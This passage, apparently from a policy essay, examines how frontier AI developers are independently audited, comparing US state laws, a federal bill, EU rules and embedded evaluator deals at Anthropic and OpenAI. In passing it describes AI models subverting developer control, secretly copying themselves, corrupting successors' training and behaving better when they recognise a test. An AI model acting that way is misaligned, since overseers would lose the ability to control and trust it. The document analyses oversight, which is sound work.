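Insurers may prefer not to cover AI at all. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers applied in 2026 to exclude it from policies, and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks reportedly stops at about $300 million. After the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited their cover for terrorism or stopped selling it, and the government had to step in. If insurers did the same after an AI disaster, a government that had made insurance compulsory would have to either stop developers from operating or waive the requirement.

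A large developer could respond by setting up its own insurance company, as Microsoft and Google have done for some other risks. The evaluator would then answer to the developer's own insurer, which would restore the original conflict of interest. Trout prefers a mutual insurer, owned jointly by the AI companies it covers. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) develops this idea and proposes that the mutual enforce standards and review incidents. Each company would lose money if another was careless, so it would have a reason to want its rivals' evaluators to be strict. But the companies might still all agree to keep standards low.

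Before the mortgage crisis, specialist bond insurers such as Ambac and MBIA guaranteed AAA-rated CDOs with their own capital, and the insurance group AIG sold similar protection. All three badly underestimated the risk, even though they would have to cover the losses. They collected premiums for years before any claims arrived, much as the rating agencies collected fees. Ambac later went bankrupt, and AIG needed a government rescue. Weil himself says that bearing the risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient.

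Insurers may also want to keep bad news private. Trout describes cyber insurers whose lawyers stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the company that had been attacked, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. A contract for an insurer's evaluation should therefore include the same right to publish as any other evaluation contract. The relying party should also ask how much the insurer would lose if the evaluator was wrong about the danger being tested. The insurer may bear nearly the whole cost when a chatbot falsely promises customers refunds, but it would bear only a tiny fraction if a model helped someone start an epidemic.

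## Checking what the law requires

The American AI laws passed in 2026 rely on outside evaluators instead of mandatory insurance, and they mostly let the developer choose the evaluator. An evaluation can therefore meet every legal requirement and still have some of the conflicts of interest that discredited auditors and rating agencies.

Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year. Connecticut and California will approve independent verification organizations (IVOs), which companies may hire if they wish. A second California law will make AI auditors register with the state.

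| | Illinois SB 315 | Connecticut pilot | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | Yearly audits of large developers from 2028 | Up to five approved IVOs, from October 2027 to March 2031 | State designation of IVOs, under rules due by January 2028 | Compulsory registration of AI auditors from 2029 |
| Who picks the evaluator | The developer | The company that wants verification | The company that wants an assessment | The law doesn't say |
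| Who pays | The developer, but never by result | The law doesn't say | The assessed company may pay market rates, but never by result | The audited company may pay a reasonable fee |
| Barred ties | A financial interest of either party in the other | Each IVO proposes its own policy | Operational or management dependence on the assessed company | Interests likely to impair independence, auditing one's own work, and some job moves |
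| Longest service | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Who oversees the evaluator | No designated body | Department of Consumer Protection | Government Operations Agency | Government Operations Agency, or the Board of Accountancy for accountants |
| What the developer gains | It obeys the law | Evidence for some lawsuits | Evidence for lawsuits | Nothing directly |

### Illinois requires an audit

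The Illinois bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 and the house 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The governor signed it on July 6. California and New York already required large developers to be open about safety, but Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit rule to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous abilities, reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and manages its internal use of them.

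The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with these duties. But the developer writes the framework and sets its own thresholds for danger, so a developer with weak commitments could pass by meeting them. A clean audit will be evidence that the developer did what it said, but anyone relying on the audit will need other evidence that this was enough to make the developer's models safe.

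The act forbids an auditor and a developer to have a "financial interest" in each other but doesn't define the term. Shares clearly count. A consultancy that helped the developer design its safety procedures might still be allowed to audit them, although someone could argue that a large consulting contract is a financial interest. The act has no cooling-off period for people who change jobs, and the auditor only has to disclose its staff's personal conflicts.

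The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. But it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. Strict limits on notes would make it harder for the auditor to support its findings and for others to check its work.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer chooses the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. State officials have a right to see only the redacted report. The report must list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest and the kinds of information they reviewed. None of these looks like a trade secret, so it would be suspicious if a developer redacted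 them.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the rule covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderately thorough audit costs at least that much. The public would notice a missing report, and that may deter developers more than the fine. The act sets no penalty for auditors who do careless work.

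Illinois will charge large developers a share of the state's cost of running the scheme, similar to the fee that funds the PCAOB. If legislators later wanted to stop developers from paying their auditors directly, they could collect the audit fees in the same way.

### Connecticut lets evaluators propose the standard

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), an organisation that wants to become an IVO proposes which harms it will check for, how much risk is acceptable and how it will measure that risk. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, describes the state as setting the safety outcomes. The text of the law gives the state the smaller role of approving the organisations that propose those outcomes.

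A company could choose among up to five IVOs and look for the one with the loosest standard. Suppose four accept no more than one serious injury per million users of a chatbot, while the fifth accepts up to five. A company whose chatbot causes three per million could go to the fifth and truthfully advertise that an approved IVO had verified it. The department could prevent this by refusing applicants whose standards are much weaker than the others', or by setting one standard for each type of product.

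A verified company can use its verification as evidence if someone sues it for an injury or property damage that the IVO's approved programme covers, but not against the attorney general or a state agency. The benefit isn't meant for a company that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required. This gives companies a reason to be honest with their evaluator, which most voluntary schemes don't.

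The department can withdraw an IVO's approval if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, and this exposes a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. That is a useful test of an evaluator when the harms are common. But the state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts. By then the department may know more about running the scheme than about whether verified models are safer.

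### California has rules for audits it doesn't require

SB 813 became law on September 9 as Chapter 179, according to the legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), although Weil wrote in 2026 that it had failed. Legislators did drop the protection from lawsuits that Weil described. An early version would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a private organisation had certified its model, so an injured person would have had to prove otherwise. Organisations applying to certify models would also have audited their own independence from industry, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813*.

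The final law is much weaker. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to write the criteria for designating IVOs but doesn't require any company to hire one, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). In a lawsuit, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, also calls the framework voluntary.

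The agency must consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts and stays free of the assessed company's control. IVOs must report each year on funding changes that affect their independence. These terms are reasonable, but the agency must decide how much each one counts. It must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology well, but they may want criteria that their companies' current evaluators can easily meet.

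From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with California law must register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can't audit a system it materially helped to design, build or run. Its staff can't discuss employment with the audited company while they work on the audit. Anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at that company in the subject of the audit can't be on the audit team.

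Earlier versions also barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit. Legislators dropped this ban, so an auditor can write a favorable report and begin job talks with the company immediately afterward.

Licensed accountants can meet the independence rules by following their profession's standards. This spares them from following two sets of rules, but their standards were written for a different kind of client, and their regulator may know little about AI. The Government Operations Agency may investigate complaints against other auditors and remove them from the register. The law doesn't provide for regular inspections or repeated tests, so a lenient auditor may escape scrutiny if its clients like its reports and nobody complains.

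California law has so far created little work for these auditors. *SB 813* (2026), a July 2026 analysis of an earlier version of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, noted that the state had enacted no independent auditing requirement for AI. Neither new law adds one. Illinois does require audits, but its law does little to define what makes an auditor independent.

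A developer that needs an Illinois audit can fix part of this by contract. It could adopt California's bans on auditors auditing their own work or discussing jobs with clients, and add the 12-month wait that California dropped. It should also require the auditor to describe gaps in its access and anything it failed to assess, as AB 1405 does.

### Two proposals in Congress

Other states are at an earlier stage. Virginia has ordered a study of IVOs, and an Ohio bill would license them for voluntary use, according to Kalkar and colleagues. Congress could replace many of these state rules with a national system.

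Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. They wanted feedback before introducing a bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page draft within hours.

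The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain a licensed IVO, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would license the IVOs. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, IVOs would audit developers twice a year and receive a liability shield.

Shielding evaluators from lawsuits would address Brundage and colleagues' worry that small auditors may refuse risky work. But if the shield also covered evaluators that don't follow good practice, it would remove one of the few penalties for a careless evaluator whose client is happy with the result. The licensing body should be able to punish bad work even when injured people can't sue.

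On July 23, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues report that licensed IVOs would assess large developers every six months. At the current pace of about one release every two months, each assessment would have to cover roughly three new models.

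Daniel King, a supporter of the bill at the Foundation for American Innovation, says that IVOs would judge whether a very large developer's framework, if followed properly, was adequate to reduce catastrophic risk. This goes beyond the Illinois audit, which a developer can pass by following a weak framework. It also requires much more judgement, which would give an evaluator more room to please its client. The bill therefore needs stricter rules on independence than an Illinois audit does.

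According to BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would also override state laws that impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. Only "very large" developers would need an IVO, and the threshold for that group is higher than for large developers. If the bill overrode the Illinois act, some companies that now expect a yearly audit might no longer need one. Congress could avoid this gap by letting states require audits of developers the federal rule leaves out.

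In early September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had hoped the committee would take it up that month and add rules on containing models after the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, Kelley (2026) reports in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

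### Europe borrows the financial rules

The European Union has copied more from financial auditing, though for online platforms and not for AI developers. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act makes platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU pay for an independent audit every year. The platform picks the auditor, but the auditor may not:

- sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit
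- accept a fee that depends on the result
- audit the same platform under the act for more than ten years in a row

The first rule still lets an accounting firm sell the platform unrelated services, such as tax advice, so the firm may have other business with the platform to lose. The penalties are far larger than in Illinois. A platform that breaks the act can owe up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $30 million for a company with revenue of $500 million.

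Platforms published the first audit reports in late 2024, most of them written by large accounting firms. Many of the overall opinions were negative, so auditors don't always give favorable opinions to the companies that hire them. But the EU's audit rules make the overall opinion negative if a platform fails even one duty. A negative opinion may therefore reflect a small fault, and readers have to look at the findings on each duty to judge how serious the failures were.

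Some auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating, although outsiders could best have compared an auditor's judgement with a regulator's in those cases. Article 37 doesn't require random back-checks like those in Gujarat either, so the reports can't show how many problems the auditors missed or played down. The ten-year limit remains untested because no auditor can reach it before the 2030s.

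In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that developers of AI models can follow to show that they comply with its AI Act. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. The developer chooses the evaluators, but they should not depend on it financially, operationally or for their management, and must be free to reach their own conclusions.

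A developer may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar enough to one it has already shown to be safe, or if it looks early for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception is understandable when evaluators are so scarce, but it could reward a developer that offers too little money, time or access. A developer that uses it should have to publish the terms it offered, so that others can judge whether it seriously tried to find an evaluator.

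### The case for competing evaluators

The American bills draw on an idea that Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, calls regulatory markets. The government decides what results it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Developers must buy this oversight but can choose among the licensed organisations. Dean Ball has argued for a version called private governance, which he compares to bank supervision, and Fathom turned that version into model legislation, according to Weil.

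Supporters argue that officials know less about AI than the people who build it, and that detailed rules soon become outdated. They say private evaluators could change their methods faster, and competition would reward those that found better ones. Hadfield's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner, 2026) cites a dispute in June in which the government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 model on national security grounds. Anthropic denied that the technique in question was dangerous, and Hadfield argues that the country had no neutral way to settle the matter.

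Hadfield also explains why the government shouldn't do all the testing itself. Nobody yet knows how much testing is enough to call a model safe, so somebody still has to develop the science. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce do some of the best independent work, but they depend on the access they can negotiate. Licences and mandatory demand for testing could attract the money and people needed for a much larger field. Hadfield works with Fathom on this idea, but the shortage of evaluators is real.

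Weil's main objection is that developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them, so IVOs would compete to please developers. If one IVO takes three weeks and passes a model while another takes three months and finds a serious fault, the first could win most of the business.

Supporters reply that licences would come with rules on conflicts of interest, and that the government could withdraw a licence. They add that under the June draft, CAISI would decide what counts as acceptable risk, with help from the White House science office, security agencies and outside experts, so IVOs couldn't compete by setting looser safety standards. IVOs would also have to report to CAISI at least twice a year. If one found a dangerous model, state or federal attorneys general could ask a court to block the model's release.

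A common standard would clearly improve on Connecticut's approach. But it wouldn't stop IVOs from competing by offering easier tests, because two evaluators can apply the same limit and still disagree about whether a model exceeds it. The attorneys general also can't act on a danger that a lenient evaluator never reports. The threat of losing a licence helps only if officials can recognise leniency, and Weil doubts that they can.

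How serious this is depends on the harm. Suppose a chatbot with a million users seriously misleads 100 of them a year, and a lenient evaluator misses a fault that doubles the number. A regulator with good complaint records would probably notice 200 cases. Now suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in 1,000, and a lenient evaluator misses a fault that doubles it. There is still about a 98% chance that no catastrophe happens in ten years, so the evaluator could keep its licence and good reputation.

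Fathom partly accepts this distinction. It wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property, and says a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. It leaves open whether there should be one IVO or many. With only one, developers couldn't look for a more lenient IVO, but its mistakes would affect all of them.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal addresses the choice of evaluator more directly. According to Fathom's summary, the proposal includes pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators. Fathom criticises OpenAI's proposal for letting developers retain their own auditors without government licences or rules on financial independence.

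Hadfield's reasons for using private evaluators don't require developers to choose the evaluator. Licensed IVOs could instead compete for work from an independent administrator, as they would under the fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose. They would still have a reason to develop better tests, but they would have to impress an administrator who gains nothing from a favourable result. Congress could amend the FRONTIER Act this way and keep both licences and competition.

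## Judging the arrangements of late 2026

Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, and no federal law requires any. Meanwhile, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies under private agreements. Anthropic has brought in the consultancy Accenture and the nonprofit METR, and OpenAI has signed up four organisations at once. Readers of the resulting reports have to judge them by the terms the developers agreed to.

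### What the developers promised

Both companies made commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the accord to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. That wording lets a developer choose its evaluator and decide what that evaluator may see and publish. A developer could keep the pledge by hiring a friendly consultancy for one short test a year.

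Dario Amodei had gone further in a September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in a passage Gyges quotes. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access close to an employee's. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how models are trained as well as how the finished ones behave. Amodei considers this the main way to verify any agreement to slow AI development. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access whether or not its rivals did, and on September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access.

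### Why evaluators are not bank examiners

Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. In the United States, federal examiners work full-time at the largest banks. They see decisions that an annual visitor would miss, and an embedded AI evaluator could have the same advantage.

But bank examiners work for public agencies. They have a legal right to a bank's records, and a banker who obstructs them can go to prison. Their agency can fine the bank, remove its managers or order it to change its practices. METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, and METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Gyges thinks that if Amodei really believes METR could check Anthropic as a regulator checks a bank, "something has gone badly wrong". Amodei cites bank examiners only as a precedent for embedding evaluators in a company, but readers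 who know banking may assume that the evaluators would have examiners' powers too.

Banks pay for much of their own supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gets most of its money from fees it charges them. These fees give a bank little influence, because it can't withhold them when it dislikes an examiner. Banks had more influence through their ability to choose a supervisor. Before the financial crisis, a lender could switch supervisors by changing its type of licence. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved in 2007 to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and which Congress later abolished. Even public supervisors may therefore cater to the companies they supervise when those companies can leave.

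Bank examiners also keep most of their findings secret, but their agency can act on a finding that the public never sees. An embedded AI evaluator has no such power and depends on publication to put pressure on a developer, so redactions weaken it more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner.

Legal powers don't guarantee good supervision either. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had found weaknesses there but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

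### Seven questions for three arrangements

The table applies the same questions to each arrangement. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models.

| Question | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picked the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's staff |
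| Who pays? | Anthropic | METR's donors, with free tokens from Anthropic | METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI, which covers Transluce's computing costs. Apollo's general policy is to charge market rates. |
| What other business exists? | Accenture uses Claude heavily and helps other companies adopt it | METR assesses other developers and uses their free tokens | Apollo sells a monitoring product, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire |
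| How long does it last? | The companies plan to invest over five years | The first assessment took 11 weeks, and Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo |
| Who controls publication? | No reporting standard exists yet | METR publishes, but Anthropic may redact anything non-public | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, but OpenAI may request redactions |
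| Who can end access? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also decides on requests for more access |
| Who checks the evaluator? | No independent overseer | No independent overseer | No independent overseer, though a board committee receives Transluce's unredacted findings |

The developer chose the evaluator in all three arrangements, and no law requires the developer to keep that evaluator. They differ much more in who pays, what other business the evaluator has and what it may publish.

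### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership on September 18. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business Faculty will lead the work. It will red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years.

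Anthropic will pay the evaluator directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic said the money should come from a pooled fund or from government, but that neither existed yet. Anthropic deserves credit for saying so. But it could already give the same money to an outside administrator, who would choose and pay the evaluator.

If all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture as fees, Accenture would receive $200 million a year. Its annual revenue is roughly $70 billion, so the firm as a whole could easily afford to lose the contract. Losing it might be much harder for Faculty, as losing Enron would have been for the Arthur Andersen partners who worked on that account.

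Accenture's other business with Anthropic is probably a bigger problem than the fee. Stanciuc reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In December 2025, the two companies formed a joint business group, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture earns money by helping other companies adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe would make those services harder to sell. Investment bank analysts had a similar conflict when they rated shares their employers were selling.

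Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Working with both companies gives Accenture less reason to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but each partnership gives it a reason not to alarm customers about AI in general.

These ties should matter less for some faults than for others. If Claude deletes or leaks a customer's data, Accenture's clients will complain to Accenture, and its own programmers may suffer too. Accenture therefore has good reasons to look for such faults, and its experience of how businesses use AI should help it find them. It has much less to gain from finding that Claude could help a stranger make a weapon.

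A favourable report is worth less the more faults an evaluator would miss or excuse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that the evaluator always passes a sound model. The chance that a fault remains after a pass is then:

| Share of faulty models the evaluator would pass | Chance of a serious fault after a favourable report |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 18% |

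Nobody knows these shares for Accenture. A reader may reasonably treat a favourable report on ordinary business faults as good news, provided Accenture describes its tests, but should not treat a favourable report on catastrophic risks as independent confirmation that a model is safe. A critical report would be much more persuasive, because it would go against Accenture's commercial interests.

### METR at Anthropic

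METR charges no fee that could distort its work, which has already produced a substantial report. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic for just over 11 weeks, until October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

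The assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because models that rapidly improve their successors could become more capable faster than anyone can make them safe. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

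Part of the evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. It also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

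#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. In return, METR's stated approach to transparency requires that it be allowed to disclose whether a developer used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the developer removed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why those rights matter. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

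Anthropic said it had cut confidential material that might help rival developers move faster. This is plausible, because details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors, and publishing them might worsen the danger METR was studying. But the right to remove anything non-public is much broader than that reason, and outsiders can't check whether the reason applies to each cut. The AI Evaluator Forum's narrower list of grounds for removal would have given readers more assurance.

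The redactions also affect some conclusions more than others. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) points out that the missing evidence includes METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report. Readers can compare the 1.9 figure with public test scores, but they have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

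METR also concluded that it had observed nothing, such as a bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns, that would stop progress from speeding up further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the redactions on this point unfortunate. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

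#### What METR found because it was inside

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. METR could read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below two there and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one important indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

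METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. No outsider could have compared the two versions of the risk report, and METR was willing to publish the difference. This is better evidence of its independence than its correction of the staff survey in February, because crossing a threshold affects how Anthropic must manage its models.

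It still isn't the hardest possible test. Amodei was already warning that AI was speeding up AI research, so METR's finding supported his public position. Cotra notes that Anthropic had also told prospective investors, in its filing to sell shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Investors may like that acceleration even if it worries safety researchers. Anthropic would probably have more to lose from a finding that its safeguards don't work.

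A reader of a favourable METR report can conclude that skilled people saw much more than outsiders normally do, had no fee at stake and were free to say whether missing evidence mattered. But the report does not show that METR examined the whole company. Two and a half people worked for 11 weeks, about half a year's work for one person, and the report covered one kind of risk. METR's social ties to AI companies also matter more where the evidence is secret.

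### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each with a different job.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control during training, testing and internal use | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
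| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a deeper assessment intended for early 2027 |

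METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

#### How the terms compare with Altman's promise

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme, partly because nobody forced OpenAI to do it, and considers the assessors credible. But Mowshowitz concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September promise of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention that promise. Mowshowitz thinks it plausibly does fulfil the Accord, which shows how little the Accord requires.

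Transluce agrees, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Its staff can examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

The critics' main complaint is about assessors' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so an employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would be unwise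 to tell Apollo.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Readers can check that expectation against the promised follow-up with Transluce. If access hasn't widened by then, calling the first phase a pilot will be a much weaker excuse for its limits.

#### What the assessors can publish

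OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo is also restricted in publishing what staff tell it. If an engineer tells an evaluator that someone switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

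That rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest misunderstandings. It also means that the reports may only vaguely reflect the assessors' most useful conversations. Readers could learn more from a list of refused confirmations than from the general conclusion, so it is worth looking for one. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain its conditions and limitations as essential to the work.

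Transluce has a similar right. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full findings. It is independent of OpenAI's managers, but it belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, so it can't replace an outside overseer.

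The most serious restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Embedding is meant to let outsiders examine such models before release. If Transluce found that an internal model deceives its users, it could tell the committee but not the public.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but its shareholders may still not want to offend a possible buyer. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it should count as part of OpenAI's own testing, not as a check on that testing.

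The four assessors also address different questions, so their reports won't be four opinions on the same one. A favourable report from Transluce would support OpenAI's tests of released models but give readers little information about its internal models. A favourable report from Apollo would mean that six people had looked for signs of subversion in the evidence OpenAI supplied and found nothing alarming, but OpenAI's staff could still know of a problem. METR's and Apollo's subjects overlap most because both examine misbehaviour in training, so readers would benefit from comparing their accounts of any training run they both cover.

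### The case for embedding and its critics

These arrangements could be badly flawed and still be better than testing finished models from outside. Apollo Research gives three reasons why such tests miss important risks:

- A model may do harm inside the company long before release, for example by secretly running copies of itself or corrupting the training of its successor.
- Safety depends on the company's procedures as well as on the model. An outsider who can only question the model can't tell whether the monitors cover every use of it.
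- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Embedding helps most with the first two. An evaluator with access to training records may also find misbehaviour that occurred before a model learned to recognise tests. Charnock and colleagues argue similarly for giving evaluators access close to an employee's, and the vulnerabilities METR found in Anthropic's monitoring system support their argument.

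Gyges, who objected that METR has only as much authority as Anthropic allows it, adds that presenting METR as a check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The November report shows that METR can find and publish something unwelcome, but it doesn't resolve the objection about authority, since Anthropic could end METR's access at any time and METR could only tell people about it.

Cotra (2026) raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk about "verifying" safety, because developers rarely make precise claims that an evaluator could prove or disprove, and nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. A model may do well on alignment tests only because it learned to pass them during training. Cotra therefore wants developers to publish the evidence,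 so that many researchers can argue about it and standards can develop.

Cotra's objection applies even to an evaluator with no conflicts of interest. It also makes the redaction of METR's evidence a bigger loss than it would be in a mature field, because other researchers can't learn from what was removed. There may be good reasons to keep some of that evidence secret, but Anthropic could still show it to a second evaluator with no ties to METR and let that evaluator publish whether it reached the same conclusion. This would tell readers whether the judgement depended on who made it, without giving competitors the details, though it would not help the wider field develop standards.
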